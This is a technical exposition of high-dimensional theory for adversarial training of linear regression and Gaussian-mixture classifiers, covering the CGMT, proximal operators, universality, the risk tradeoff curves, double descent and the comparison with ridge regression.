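So far the theorem concerns the value of the training objective, but we want the error of the weights that attain it. Suppose the auxiliary minimum is close to φ\*, and every z whose length differs noticeably from a\* gives an auxiliary value higher by at least a fixed amount. The lower bound doesn't require convexity, so it also applies to the primary problem restricted to those z and shows that they do worse there too. The upper bound places the unrestricted primary minimum near φ\*, so the primary minimizer must have length close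 to a\*. The same argument works for other properties of the minimizer, such as its alignment with the true weights.

### Least squares by hand

For least squares, the auxiliary problem is

minimize over z, maximize over ‖u‖₂ ≤ 1: ‖z‖₂·gᵀu + ‖u‖₂·hᵀz − uᵀω

We first fix the length of u at b and choose its direction. The best direction is that of ‖z‖₂g − ω, which leaves b·(‖ ‖z‖₂g − ω ‖₂ + hᵀz). Next we fix ‖z‖₂ = a and choose the direction of z. The term hᵀz is smallest when z points opposite to h, which gives hᵀz = −a‖h‖₂.

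Only lengths of Gaussian vectors remain, and these are almost constant in high dimensions. The vector ag − ω has n independent entries of variance a² + σ², so its length is about √n·√(a² + σ²), and the length of h is about √d. After division by √d, the objective is b times

√α·√(a² + σ²) − a

For α > 1 this is always positive, so the maximum over b is at b = 1. Setting the derivative with respect to a to zero gives √α·a = √(a² + σ²), and therefore

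a² = σ²/(α − 1)

This is the known error of least squares. The minimum value is σ√(α − 1), so the sum of squared residuals is about (n − d) times the noise variance, which is also the standard result.

For α < 1, the expression becomes negative once a² exceeds σ²α/(1 − α). The best choice is then b = 0, and the objective is zero for every larger a, so the training objective has no unique minimizer in this interpolating regime. The smallest possible error among the interpolating solutions, σ²α/(1 − α), is the variance term in Hastie and colleagues' formula for the minimum-norm solution.

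### Adding the attack

Javanmard and colleagues follow the same route for ℓ2-adversarial training. As before, N = ‖θ‖₂/√d is the scaled length of the weights. Write v = ω − Xz for the training residuals divided by √d. With the closed form of the attacked loss, and up to a constant factor, training minimizes

ℓ(v,z) = (1/2d)·Σᵢ (|vᵢ| + εN)²

The data matrix is still hidden in v. To bring it out, treat v as a free variable and enforce the equation v = ω − Xz with a vector u of multipliers, one for each sample:

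min over z and v, max over u: (1/√d)·(uᵀXz − uᵀω + uᵀv) + ℓ(v,z)

This adds a maximization over u, but X now appears only in uᵀXz. The remaining terms are convex in z and v and concave in u. The CGMT also requires z and u to lie in bounded sets, so the proof restricts them to balls large enough not to affect the solution in the limit. Replacing uᵀXz with ‖z‖₂gᵀu + ‖u‖₂hᵀz then gives the auxiliary problem.

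The next task is to remove the vectors. As before, maximizing over the direction of u leaves only its length β. The attack complicates the choice of z, because N depends on θ₀ + √d·z while the other terms depend on z. The proof separates them by writing ℓ, which is convex in z, as a maximum of linear functions of z with slope q. Only the length γ of q survives. Two lengths of sums of vectors remain, and the identity

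‖x‖₂ = min over τ > 0 of ‖x‖₂²/(2τ) + τ/2

turns them into squares, which average out easily, at the price of two more scalars, τ_g and τ_h. The auxiliary problem is not obviously convex, so the proof uses the convexity of the primary problem to justify exchanging minima and maxima along the way.

The result is a max-min problem in five numbers. In the notation used here, with s = √(a² + σ²) and κ = τ_g/β, its objective is

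D = αs²/(2(1 + κ)) + αE + βτ_g/2 − a(β² + γ²)/(2τ_h) − aτ_h/2 + γ√(a²β²/τ_h² + V²)

It is minimized over a and τ_g and maximized over β, γ and τ_h. The term E comes from the attack. Let ρ = γ(1 + κ)/(αεs). If ρ ≤ √(2/π), then E = 0. Otherwise

E = s²/(2κ(1 + κ))·(erf(t/√2) − ρt)

where erf(t/√2) is the probability that a standard normal variable lies between −t and t, and t solves

ρ = t/κ + t·erf(t/√2) + √(2/π)·exp(−t²/2)

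The solution gives the two quantities needed to compute the risks, which are the error a and the scaled length of the weights, N = ts/(εκ). The theorem holds for every α > 0 when ε > 0, but when ε = 0 it requires α > 1, because otherwise the training problem has many solutions.

The table gives the meaning of each variable at the solution, with values for two samples per dimension and σ = V = 1.

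| Variable | Meaning | ε = 0 | ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | scaled distance from the trained weights to the true ones | 1.00 | 0.65 |
| β | length of u, whose entries measure how hard each sample pulls on the weights | 1.00 | 1.64 |
| γ | rate at which the attacked loss rises with the weight length N | 0 | 1.03 |
| τ_g | size of the difference between residuals before and after fitting | 1.00 | 0.51 |
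| τ_h | rate at which a larger error a worsens the fit | 1.00 | 1.25 |

When ε = 0, γ is zero, and eliminating β, τ_g and τ_h leaves ½(√α·√(a² + σ²) − a)², as in the hand calculation above.

The solution requires numerical optimization when ε > 0. D is jointly convex in a and τ_g and jointly concave in the other three variables, so it has no false optima. Javanmard and colleagues note that gradient descent in these few dimensions finds the solution quickly and accurately, with a one-dimensional search for t at each step. In the example, adversarial training reduces N from its least-squares value of 1.41 to 0.78, the standard risk from 2.00 to 1.42, and the robust risk at ε_test = 0.5 from 4.10 to 2.31.

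### Proximal operators

A standard tool of convex optimization sits inside D. Given a function f, a number x and a parameter κ > 0, consider

minimize over v: (x − v)²/(2κ) + f(v)

The minimizing v is called the proximal operator of f at x, and the minimum value is the Moreau envelope. The proximal operator moves x towards lower values of f, and a larger κ lets it move x further.

In the auxiliary problem, every training sample solves a small problem of this kind. The number x is a Gaussian variable with variance a² + σ², just like the residual on a fresh input. The number v is the residual after training, and f is the loss. For ordinary least squares, f(v) = v²/2 and v = x/(1 + κ), so training shrinks all residuals by the same factor. For the attacked loss, f(v) = (|v| + εN)²/2 with N at its final value, and the solution is

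v = sign(x)·max(|x| − κεN, 0)/(1 + κ)

In the example, κ = 0.31 and κεN = 0.12. A residual of 1 shrinks to 0.67, and any residual smaller than 0.12 in magnitude becomes exactly zero because the attacked loss has a kink at zero, as an ℓ1 penalty does. Adversarial training therefore fits a fraction erf(t/√2) of the samples perfectly, about 8% here, even with twice as many samples as dimensions.

*Precise Error Analysis of Regularized M-estimators in High-dimensions* (Thrampoulidis, Abbasi and Hassibi, 2016) showed that this structure holds, under mild conditions, for any convex loss on the residuals plus any convex penalty on the weights. The limiting error comes from solving a min-max problem in four scalars, and the loss and penalty affect that problem only through their average Moreau envelopes. These averages are smooth even when the loss has kinks. Under weak conditions they are also strictly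 convex even when the loss is not, so the limiting error is unique. The attacked loss does not quite fit this framework because the length of the weight vector appears inside every sample's loss, so Javanmard and colleagues need a fifth variable.

### Self-consistent equations and the replica method

Instead of searching for the optimum of a scalar problem, we can set its derivatives to zero. For adversarial regression, eliminating β, γ, τ_g and τ_h in favor of κ, N and λ = γ/N leaves four equations:

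- a² = (κλV)² + α·E[(x − v)²]
- N² = ((1 − κλ)V)² + α·E[(x − v)²]
- 1 − κλ = α·(1 − E[dv/dx])
- λN = αε·(E|v| + εN)

Here E[·] is an average over the Gaussian variable x, and v is the proximal operator above. The equations are self-consistent because the averages on the right depend on the unknowns a, N, κ and λ. If we fix λ in advance and set v = x/(1 + κ), the first and third equations become those that Thrampoulidis and colleagues obtain for ridge regression with penalty λ. Adversarial training thus acts partly like ridge regression with a penalty that depends on its own solution. In the example, this penalty is 1.32.

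The usual way to solve such systems is to start from a guess, substitute it into the right-hand side, and repeat with the result. Thrampoulidis and colleagues found that this converged in their own problems, but they left open which conditions guarantee convergence.

Most work on adversarial classification states its results as a few scalar equations. *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training* (Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues, 2024) describes the trained classifier by three summary statistics: its alignment with the true weights, its squared length, and its size in the dual of the attack norm. These statistics come from eight equations. Four depend on the loss and the label noise, and four on the regularizer and the attack norm, so changing the regularizer changes only the second four.

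Equations of this kind first came from statistical physics, where researchers derive them with the replica method. This method treats the training loss as an energy and gives each weight vector θ a probability proportional to exp(−b·loss). As b grows, the probability concentrates on the minimizer. The properties of the minimizer follow from the logarithm of the normalizing constant Z, averaged over random data sets. Averaging Zᵐ for a whole number m is easier than averaging log Z, because Zᵐ describes m copies of the model, or replicas, trained on the same data. Physicists compute the average of Zᵐ for whole numbers m, extend the formula to all real m, and use the fact that (Zᵐ − 1)/m approaches log Z as m goes to zero.

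No general theorem justifies the extension from whole numbers to zero. The calculation also swaps the order of limits and usually assumes that all replicas are statistically alike. A replica calculation alone is therefore a well-informed conjecture. For convex training problems, the CGMT can provide an independent proof, and Vilucchio and colleagues prove their equations with a version of Gordon's theorem. The replica method remains useful where the loss is not convex and the CGMT does not apply.

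### Agreement at finite size

The theorems describe infinite dimensions, but the quantities they rely on are already close to their limits in moderate dimensions. The length of a Gaussian vector with 1,000 entries typically differs from √1,000 by about 2%. For least squares, the average error a² is exactly σ²d/(n − d − 1) at every size, compared with a limit of σ²d/(n − d). With twice as many samples as dimensions, the limit is off by 0.2% at d = 500 and by 5% at d = 20.

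No such finite-size formula exists for adversarial training, so researchers check the limits by simulation. Javanmard and colleagues trained regression models in 1,000 dimensions by gradient descent, and the models' risks closely matched the predicted tradeoff curves at several sample ratios. Vilucchio and colleagues compared their classification curves with simulations on ten random data sets in 1,000 dimensions. For convex estimators without an attacker, Thrampoulidis and colleagues report accurate predictions with a few hundred samples and dimensions, and in some cases with a few tens.

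### Do the inputs have to be Gaussian?

Gordon's inequality requires a Gaussian matrix. Real data are not Gaussian, but this often matters less than one would expect because a linear model uses an input x only through ⟨x,θ⟩, a sum over many coordinates. If no small group of coordinates dominates the sum, it is close to Gaussian by the central limit theorem. The resulting principle, called Gaussian universality, is that the training and test errors depend on the input distribution only through its mean and covariance.

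Andrea Montanari and Basil Saeed proved a general theorem of this kind in *Universality of empirical risk minimization* (2022). The proof gradually turns the original inputs into Gaussian ones with the same mean and covariance, and shows that the minimum training loss barely changes along the way. The main condition is that ⟨x,θ⟩ be nearly Gaussian for every θ in the set over which the loss is minimized. This set typically excludes weight vectors with a few very large entries, because ⟨x,θ⟩ may not be nearly Gaussian for them. For example, if each coordinate of x is +1 or −1 and θ has a single nonzero entry, ⟨x,θ⟩ takes only two values, however large d is.

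Predicting test error requires an additional assumption beyond those needed for training error, because two problems can have the same minimum value but different minimizers. *Universality of High-Dimensional Logistic Regression and a Novel CGMT under Dependence* (Mallory, Huang and Austern, 2025) therefore also assumes that, for Gaussian data, weights of any size other than the minimizer's have a clearly higher training loss. One can check this with the CGMT because the assumption involves only the Gaussian problem.

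These proofs do not directly cover adversarial training. They apply to losses that depend on the weights only through ⟨x,θ⟩, with any penalty added separately, and the proof of Mallory and colleagues is specific to logistic regression with a ridge penalty. Under attack, each sample's loss also depends on ε‖θ‖_dual. One might fix this norm, apply universality to the resulting ordinary loss, and then minimize over the norm, but the universality result would have to hold uniformly over all values of the norm. Vilucchio and colleagues cite universality to support their Gaussian assumption but do not extend it to attacked losses. So far, the evidence that the adversarial formulas hold beyond Gaussian inputs comes mainly from simulations, such as those of Taheri and colleagues with other light-tailed distributions. Random features models, which first apply a fixed nonlinear layer, need a separate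 argument because the attacker perturbs the input to that layer.

Universality can also fail for ordinary losses. If every input is a Gaussian vector multiplied by its own random scale, then ⟨x,θ⟩ is not Gaussian in any dimension, and matching the covariance is not enough. The CGMT can still handle this case, because the matrix is Gaussian once the scales are known. *Characterization of Gaussian Universality Breakdown in High-Dimensional Empirical Risk Minimization* (2026) studies where universality stops holding for a broad class of inputs, including any data made by passing Gaussian noise through a function that changes at a bounded rate, as many image generators do.

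### Recent extensions of the theorem

The standard CGMT requires a matrix with independent, identically distributed Gaussian entries. If all inputs share a covariance matrix Σ, a change of variables meets this requirement by moving Σ from the data to the weights. But no single change of variables works for two classes with different covariances. Akhtiamov and colleagues solve this by giving each group of samples its own pair of vectors g and h. Their theorem allows any fixed number k of groups, but the factor 2 in Gordon's bound becomes 2ᵏ. They apply it to regression on data from several sources and to mixtures of two Gaussians with arbitrary covariances.

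Mallory and colleagues instead drop the assumption that samples are independent, because data augmentation adds altered copies of each training input to the data. Their version of the CGMT allows correlations between samples and between coordinates, provided the dependence has a low-rank structure. They find that augmentation lowers the test risk substantially when it uses the full structure of the problem, such as exactly which coordinates are interchangeable, but may do almost nothing when that knowledge is partial. This result does not cover adversarial training, because its alterations to the training inputs depend on the weights being trained.

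## Linear regression with finite data

With a finite sample, the trained weights contain estimation error, which raises both the standard and the robust risk above the frontier. Adversarial training makes the model less sensitive to attacks, as it does with unlimited data. It also reduces the random error in the weights, so it can lower the standard risk too.

### The algorithmic tradeoff curve

Javanmard and colleagues fix the attacker's budget at ε_test = 0.5 and vary only the training budget ε. Each ε gives one trained model, and so one pair of standard and robust risks. For a given sample ratio α, these pairs form the algorithmic tradeoff curve. Their plot uses unit noise and unit signal (σ = V = 1), with simulations in 1,000 dimensions.

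Solving their formulas for this case gives the values below. Each cell shows the standard risk, then the robust risk.

| Training budget ε | α = 0.5 | α = 2 | α = 10 | Unlimited data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.50, 4.42 | 2.00, 4.10 | 1.11, 2.28 | 1.00, 2.05 |
| 0.25 | 2.50, 4.42 | 1.53, 2.87 | 1.12, 1.98 | 1.05, 1.84 |
| 0.5 | 2.40, 4.20 | 1.42, 2.31 | 1.25, 1.84 | 1.23, 1.76 |
| 0.75 | 2.13, 3.54 | 1.49, 2.05 | 1.56, 1.86 | 1.65, 1.86 |
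| 1 | 1.90, 2.92 | 1.70, 1.97 | 2.00, 2.00 | 2.00, 2.00 |

For α = 0.5, the first row is the minimum-norm solution, which adversarial training approaches as ε goes to zero.

With two samples per dimension, raising ε from 0 to about 0.5 lowers both the standard and robust risks. The standard risk is lowest there, and raising ε further increases it while still lowering the robust risk, which is lowest near ε = 1. Beyond that, both risks rise. With ten samples per dimension, the tradeoff between the two risks runs from about ε = 0.12 to 0.6, and with unlimited data from 0 to 0.5.

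All the curves end at the same point, where both risks are 2.00 because the model always predicts zero. Ribeiro and colleagues prove that, for ℓ2 attacks, the zero model solves the training problem exactly when ε is at least ‖Xᵀy‖₂/‖y‖₁, where X holds the training inputs and y the outputs. For Gaussian data in the proportional limit, this threshold becomes

√( (π/2) · (V²/(V² + σ²) + 1/α) )

In the example, it is 1.98 for α = 0.5, 1.25 for α = 2 and 0.97 for α = 10. With unlimited data it falls to 0.89, the budget above which no linear predictor is more robust than the zero predictor.

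### Reaching the frontier

As α grows, the algorithmic curve converges to the Pareto frontier. Javanmard and colleagues prove that for every point on the frontier, there is a training budget ε at which the two risks converge to that point when n and d first go to infinity at a fixed ratio α, and α then goes to infinity.

With unlimited data, the average training loss is the robust risk at budget ε, and the predictor that minimizes it is a shrunken copy of the true weights θ₀. A budget of zero gives θ₀. Increasing ε from zero to ε_test shrinks the weights continuously from θ₀ to the most robust predictor, so the budgets in between trace out the whole frontier. A training budget above ε_test shrinks the weights too far and raises both risks, as the last column shows for ε = 0.75.

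The theorem gives no rate of convergence, but the formulas can be solved at any α. The lowest robust risk that adversarial training reaches is 1.97 at α = 2 and 1.83 at α = 10, compared with 1.76 on the frontier.

With unlimited data, training with the attacker's budget minimizes robust risk. With two samples per dimension, the best training budget is about twice the attacker's, and training with the attacker's budget of ε = 0.5 raises the robust risk from 1.97 to 2.31. The larger budget helps by shrinking the weights, which contain a lot of estimation error that makes them longer and gives the attacker more to exploit. With half a sample per dimension, every training budget below the zero threshold of 1.98 does worse under attack than ignoring the input.

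### When adversarial training lowers the standard risk

Javanmard and colleagues prove what happens to the standard risk at small budgets when α > 1:

standard risk = σ²α/(α − 1) − 2√(2/π)·σ³α^(3/2) / [(α − 1)²·√(σ² + V²(α − 1))]·ε + O(ε²)

The first term is the risk of ordinary least squares. The coefficient of ε is negative whenever there is noise, so a small enough budget lowers the standard risk, however large the fixed ratio α is. The size of the gain depends strongly on α. For σ = V = 1, the initial slope is about −175 at α = 1.1, −3.2 at α = 2 and −0.2 at α = 10. The slope diverges as α approaches 1, where the risk of least squares also diverges, and shrinks roughly like 1/α for large α.

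This expansion covers only small budgets. For larger ones, Javanmard and colleagues rely on plots of the exact formulas, alongside simulations averaged over 100 random data sets. At α = 10, they find that the standard risk starts to rise at about ε = 0.15. A finer numerical solution of the formulas puts the minimum near ε = 0.12, where adversarial training has lowered the risk only from 1.11 to 1.10. From about ε = 0.23, the model is less accurate than ordinary least squares, and by ε = 0.5 its standard risk is 1.25.

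Below α = 1, their plots show the standard risk falling over small and moderate budgets, most steeply when α is close to 1. At α = 0.5, the risk is still 2.50 to two decimals at ε = 0.25, because the model fits about 99.8% of the training samples exactly and is almost identical to the minimum-norm solution. At ε = 0.5 it still fits 87% of them exactly. Most of the decrease in risk comes between ε = 0.5 and 1.25. The risk reaches its minimum of 1.79 near ε = 1.4, then rises toward 2.00.

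Whether adversarial training helps or hurts accuracy therefore depends on both the amount of data and the budget. At ε = 0.5, adversarial training lowers the standard risk from 2.00 to 1.42 with two samples per dimension but raises it from 1.11 to 1.25 with ten. This agrees with the neural-network experiments that prompted the theory.

### Less variance, more bias

The attack term shrinks the weights by penalizing long weight vectors. The first self-consistent equation splits the error a² into squared bias and variance. The squared bias, (κλV)², comes from shrinking the true signal by a factor of 1 − κλ. The variance, α·E[(x − v)²], is the random error due to the particular training sample.

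At α = 2, ordinary least squares has no bias and a variance of 1. Adversarial training with ε = 0.5 reduces the variance to 0.256 and adds a squared bias of 0.165, so the total error falls by more than half. Doubling ε to 1 reduces the variance further, to 0.03, but raises the squared bias to 0.67, so the total error rises to about 0.70.

At α = 10, the variance of least squares is only 0.11, so reducing it can lower the risk by at most that much. A budget of 0.5 removes 0.07 of variance but adds 0.21 of squared bias. A small budget still helps because shrinking the weights slightly adds squared bias in proportion to ε² but lowers the variance in proportion to ε.

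The same comparison shows why noise matters. Without noise, least squares recovers the true weights exactly when α > 1, so there is no variance to remove and shrinkage can only add bias.

### The double-descent peak moves

Javanmard and colleagues plot the standard risk against d/n for several training budgets. They find that the double-descent peak, which is at d/n = 1 for ordinary training, persists under adversarial training but moves to larger d/n as ε grows. They do not prove where the peak lies. For σ = V = 1, solving the formulas numerically gives these positions:

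| Training budget ε | Peak at d/n | Standard risk at the peak |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | infinite |
| 0.25 | about 1.3 | 3.7 |
| 0.5 | about 1.7 | 2.5 |
| 1 | about 3.5 | 2.1 |

By ε = 1, the peak is only a slight bump, since a model that always predicts zero has a risk of 2.00. As with ordinary training, the lowest risk occurs when there are more samples than dimensions.

The peak moves because the attack penalizes long weights. Just above d/n = 1, a model needs very long weights to fit the training data exactly. The penalty outweighs the benefit of a perfect fit, so the trained model leaves most residuals nonzero. With more dimensions, much shorter weights can interpolate the same data, and the benefit outweighs the penalty. For ε = 0.5, the share of samples that the model fits exactly rises from 8% at d/n = 0.5 to about 70% at the peak. The peak thus lies where the model is close to interpolating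 but still needs fairly long weights to do so.

Results for finite data sets agree with this explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues prove that, when d > n and the inputs are linearly independent, adversarial training returns exactly the minimum-norm interpolator if ε is below a threshold computable from the data. In their example with 60 samples, the threshold rises as they add features, so a fixed budget eventually falls below it. *Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression* (2022) also reports abrupt changes in behavior as the number of features grows at a fixed budget. In the proportional limit, the change is gradual because the fraction of samples fitted exactly rises smoothly with d/n.

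### Would ridge regression do as well?

If adversarial training improves accuracy by shrinking the weights, ridge regression should be able to do the same. The table compares the lowest risks each method can reach when we tune its budget or penalty separately for each risk. The setting is the same as before, with σ = V = 1 and ε_test = 0.5.

| α | Standard risk, adversarial training | Standard risk, ridge | Robust risk, adversarial training | Robust risk, ridge |
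|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.79 | 1.78 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 1.42 | 1.41 | 1.97 | 1.97 |
| 10 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.83 | 1.83 |

In this model, adversarial training cannot achieve lower standard risk than tuned ridge regression. If the true weights θ₀ are independent Gaussian draws, as in the simulations of Javanmard and colleagues, ridge regression with the right penalty computes the posterior mean, which is the average of all possible weight vectors weighted by their probability given the data. No other estimator has a smaller expected squared error. For σ = V = 1, the excess risk of tuned ridge regression over the noise is (√(α² + 4) − α)/2. The conclusion also holds for fixed θ₀, because the limiting risks of both methods in this model depend on θ₀ only through its length.

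A similar argument applies to the robust risk, which increases with both the error a and the length of the weights. Multiplying the posterior mean by a constant between 0 and 1 gives the best trade-off between the two. Tuned ridge regression followed by this rescaling therefore does at least as well as ℓ2-adversarial training on both risks at once. It lowers the best robust risk only slightly, from 1.97 to 1.95 at α = 2 and from 1.83 to 1.82 at α = 10. At α = 0.5, the best constant is zero, so no estimator beats ignoring the input at this test budget.

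Adversarial training and ridge regression also behave alike on real data. Ribeiro and colleagues fitted both to records of 442 diabetes patients with ten variables each. As they increased the adversarial budget or ridge penalty, the weights followed very similar paths, except that adversarial training set them all to exactly zero at a finite budget, while ridge regression only shrank them toward zero.

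So in this setting, the gain in accuracy is no evidence that training on attacked inputs has any benefit beyond ordinary shrinkage. The comparison applies only to ℓ2 attacks on independent inputs of equal variance, where every direction is equally useful to the attacker and ridge regression shrinks all directions equally.

### One budget shared across the data

The connection to ridge regression is exact for a slightly different adversary, called a Wasserstein adversary. Like the attacker that Mehrabi and colleagues analyzed, it has a single budget for all inputs, instead of one for each. It is named after the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one must move the mass of one probability distribution to obtain another.

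Aolaritei, Shafiee and Dörfler (2022), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Estimation in High Dimensions*, derive the exact limiting error of regression trained against such an adversary. If b limits the root-mean-square distance by which the attacker moves the inputs, the worst-case squared loss is

(√L + b‖θ‖₂)²

where L is the ordinary mean squared training residual. Setting the derivative to zero shows that, unless the trained model interpolates or predicts zero, it is a ridge solution with penalty b√L/‖θ‖₂. Choosing b is then just another way of choosing the ridge penalty, and the best b gives the same standard risk as tuned ridge regression.

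With the squared loss, the limiting error is found by solving a min-max problem over four scalars. Aolaritei and colleagues also treat other convex losses. If the budget limits the average distance instead of the root-mean-square distance, and the loss grows at most linearly, as the absolute error does, the attack adds a penalty proportional to ‖θ‖₂. With a root-mean-square budget and a general smooth loss, there is usually no such explicit penalty, and their proof requires the budget to stay below a bound.

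They tested the formulas with true weights that were about 90% zeros, a noise variance of 0.1, and 0.8 dimensions per sample. The theory predicted the best budget well from 500 dimensions upward, including when they replaced the Gaussian inputs with Bernoulli or Poisson inputs of the same mean and variance. Their theorems give the estimation error, from which the standard risk follows, but they leave the tradeoff between standard and robust risk to future work.

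### Other norms, covariances and training dynamics

Javanmard and colleagues derive their formulas for ℓ2 attacks on independent inputs. They note that their proof extends to correlated Gaussian inputs, but they do not carry out the longer derivation this requires.

For other attack norms, bounds can replace exact limits. Ribeiro and Schön (2022), in *Overparameterized Linear Regression under Adversarial Attacks*, show that dropping the cross term from the robust risk of a linear predictor changes it by at most a factor of two, whether or not the data are Gaussian. Existing results on accuracy and weight norm are therefore enough to approximate the robust risk. This approximation can show that a risk grows without limit, but it is too coarse to locate the best training budget or to distinguish adversarial training from ridge regression.

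*Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* (2026) derives the exact dynamics of the risks during training with stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights using a few samples at a time.

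## Classifying a mixture of two Gaussians

A linear classifier predicts the sign of ⟨x,θ⟩, so multiplying its weights θ by a positive number changes none of its predictions. In regression, most of the effect of adversarial training comes from shrinking the weights, which would not change a classifier's errors. Adversarial training changes those errors only if it changes the direction of θ, and whether it does depends on the attack norm and the amount of data.

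In the mixture model, inputs with label y have mean yμ and covariance Σ, so the margin y⟨x,θ⟩ is Gaussian with mean ⟨μ,θ⟩ and variance θᵀΣθ in both classes. This gives

- standard error = Φ(−⟨μ,θ⟩ / √(θᵀΣθ))
- robust error = Φ((ε_test‖θ‖_dual − ⟨μ,θ⟩) / √(θᵀΣθ))

Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi find the limits of both errors after adversarial training with ℓp attacks and a convex, decreasing loss. Below, Σ is the identity matrix unless stated otherwise, and V = ‖μ‖₂ is half the distance between the two means.

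### The best classifiers when the means are known

*Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues, 2020) derives the lowest robust error that any classifier could reach if it knew μ, for ℓ2 attacks with a budget below V. The best classifier is linear, so no deep network can beat it. The proof uses the classical fact that, among all regions with a given Gaussian probability, half-spaces gain the least probability when expanded by a distance ε. An attacker expands the region of misclassified inputs in this way.

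Attacking a linear classifier has the same effect as moving the two means closer together, from ±μ to ±μ(1 − ε/V). If the classes are equally common, the best boundary lies midway between the means both before and after this move. There is then no tradeoff between standard and adversarial error, because one classifier minimizes both.

Unequal classes do create a tradeoff between accuracy and robustness. When the means are closer, an input carries less information about its label, so the best classifier relies more on which class is common. Dobriban and colleagues illustrate this with V = 1, ε = 0.5 and a positive class that makes up 20% of the data. The most accurate classifier predicts +1 when the input's coordinate along μ exceeds 0.69, and the most robust one when it exceeds 1.39. Evaluating their formulas gives a standard error of 11.2% and a robust error of 20.8% for the first threshold,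 against 13.7% and 18.6% for the second. The added errors on unperturbed inputs fall on the rare class, whose error rate rises from 38% to 65%.

Adding a third class whose mean lies between the other two creates a discontinuity. An attacker can push any input out of a region narrower than 2ε, so such a region is useless. As the middle class becomes rarer, the most robust classifier among those that divide the line into three intervals at some point drops the middle interval abruptly, rather than narrowing it gradually to nothing.

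For ℓ∞ attacks, the best linear classifier uses a soft-thresholded μ as its weights, meaning that every coordinate of μ is moved toward zero by ε and those smaller than ε in magnitude are set to zero. These small coordinates get no weight because the attacker can do more damage through them than they contribute. Soft-thresholding generally changes the direction of the weights, so ℓ∞ attacks can cause a tradeoff between standard and robust error even when the classes are equally common. For example, suppose the coordinates of μ are Gaussian with variance 1/d and ε = 1/√d. Using μ itself as the weights gives a standard error of 15.9% and a robust error of 42.0%, while the soft-thresholded μ gives 20.7% and 34.9%.

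### Robust separability

With a finite sample, the first thing to know is whether a linear classifier can fit all the training data even under attack. The data are robustly separable if some θ satisfies

yᵢ⟨xᵢ,θ⟩ − ε‖θ‖_dual > 0 for every training sample i.

Geometrically, every training input lies on the correct side of the boundary and is more than ε away from it in the attacker's norm.

Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi prove that there is a sharp threshold α\*. In the proportional limit, the data are almost surely robustly separable if α is below α\* and almost surely not if α is above it. For ℓ2 attacks, one can write their formula in terms of k, the cosine of the angle between θ and μ:

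α\* = max over k of (1 − k²) / E[(ε − kV + g)₊²]

Here g is a standard normal variable and (·)₊ replaces negative numbers by zero. A θ of length 1 chosen independently of the noise in the training inputs has Gaussian margins with mean kV and variance 1, and the denominator is the mean square of the amount by which these margins fall short of ε. The part of θ perpendicular to μ has squared length 1 − k², and it can be fitted to the noise to make up the shortfalls. This is possible if α times the mean squared shortfall is less than 1 − k².

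If V and ε are both zero, the labels are random and the formula gives α\* = 2. Other values are:

| ℓ2 budget ε | α\* for V = 1 | α\* for V = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.7 | 21 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 6.0 |
| 1 | 0.72 | 2.1 |

A larger budget lowers the threshold, and means that are further apart raise it. The second trend can reverse if ε is a fixed multiple of V, as in Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi. At ε = V, doubling V from 1 to 2 lowers the threshold from 0.72 to 0.43, because ε doubles too.

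For a general norm, let t be the component of θ along μ and z the rest. The threshold becomes

α\* = max over a ≥ 0 and t of ω(a,t)² / E[(1 − Vt + √(a² + t²)·g)₊²]

The paper's general statement has a minimum where its worked examples use the maximum. The attack norm enters only through ω(a,t). This is the average, over random unit vectors, of the largest inner product with any z that is perpendicular to μ, has length at most a and keeps ‖θ‖_dual at or below 1/ε. Without an attack, ω is a. An ℓ∞ perturbation of size ε/√d has Euclidean length at most ε, so the threshold for this ℓ∞ attack is at least as high as for an ℓ2 attack with budget ε.

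The results for other covariances require μ to be an eigenvector of Σ. More variance along μ then lowers the threshold, because it moves more inputs near or across the boundary.

### Below the threshold: the robust maximum-margin classifier

If the data are robustly separable, multiplying a separating θ by ever larger numbers drives the training loss to zero. The weights then grow without limit during training, but their direction settles down. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi use earlier results on gradient descent to show that it converges to the direction of the robust maximum-margin classifier, which solves

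minimize ‖θ‖₂² subject to yᵢ⟨xᵢ,θ⟩ − ε‖θ‖_dual ≥ 1 for every i.

Equivalently, among all θ of Euclidean length 1, this direction maximizes

(smallest margin yᵢ⟨xᵢ,θ⟩ in the training data) − ε‖θ‖_dual.

For ℓ2 attacks, ‖θ‖_dual is the Euclidean length, which is 1 for every candidate. The attack therefore subtracts the same ε from every candidate's margin, and adversarial training returns the ordinary maximum-margin direction for any data set that is robustly separable at the training budget. It changes neither the standard error nor the robust error at any given test budget. In the paper's plots, robust accuracy falls as ε grows only because the test budget rises together with the training budget.

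For other norms, the subtracted term varies with direction. For a single training input x = (2, 1) with label +1, the ordinary maximum-margin direction is (0.89, 0.45), parallel to x. An ℓ∞ attack with ε = 0.5 subtracts 0.5·‖θ‖₁, which favors concentrated weights and moves the best direction to (0.95, 0.32). An ℓ1 attack with the same ε subtracts 0.5 times the largest absolute weight, which favors even weights and moves the best direction to (0.83, 0.55). In the simulations of Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi, the coordinates of μ were independent Gaussian draws, so μ was neither concentrated nor even. Training against either kind of attack lowered standard accuracy in the separable regime.

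### Above the threshold

If the data are not robustly separable, the training loss has a finite minimizer θ. The CGMT reduces the training problem to a min-max over six scalars, whose solution gives the component t of θ along μ, the length a of the component orthogonal to μ, and the dual norm of θ. The standard test error is Φ(−Vt/√(a² + t²)). Replacing Vt with Vt − ε_test‖θ‖_dual gives the robust test error. For ℓ2 attacks, three scalars are enough. The theoretical curves closely match simulations in 400 dimensions, averaged over 100 trials, with V close to 1.

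With ℓ2 attacks, standard accuracy stays flat as ε grows until the data stop being separable. It then rises, at every α plotted, until ε is so large that the trained weights become zero. In regression, by contrast, a large enough ε makes the model less accurate.

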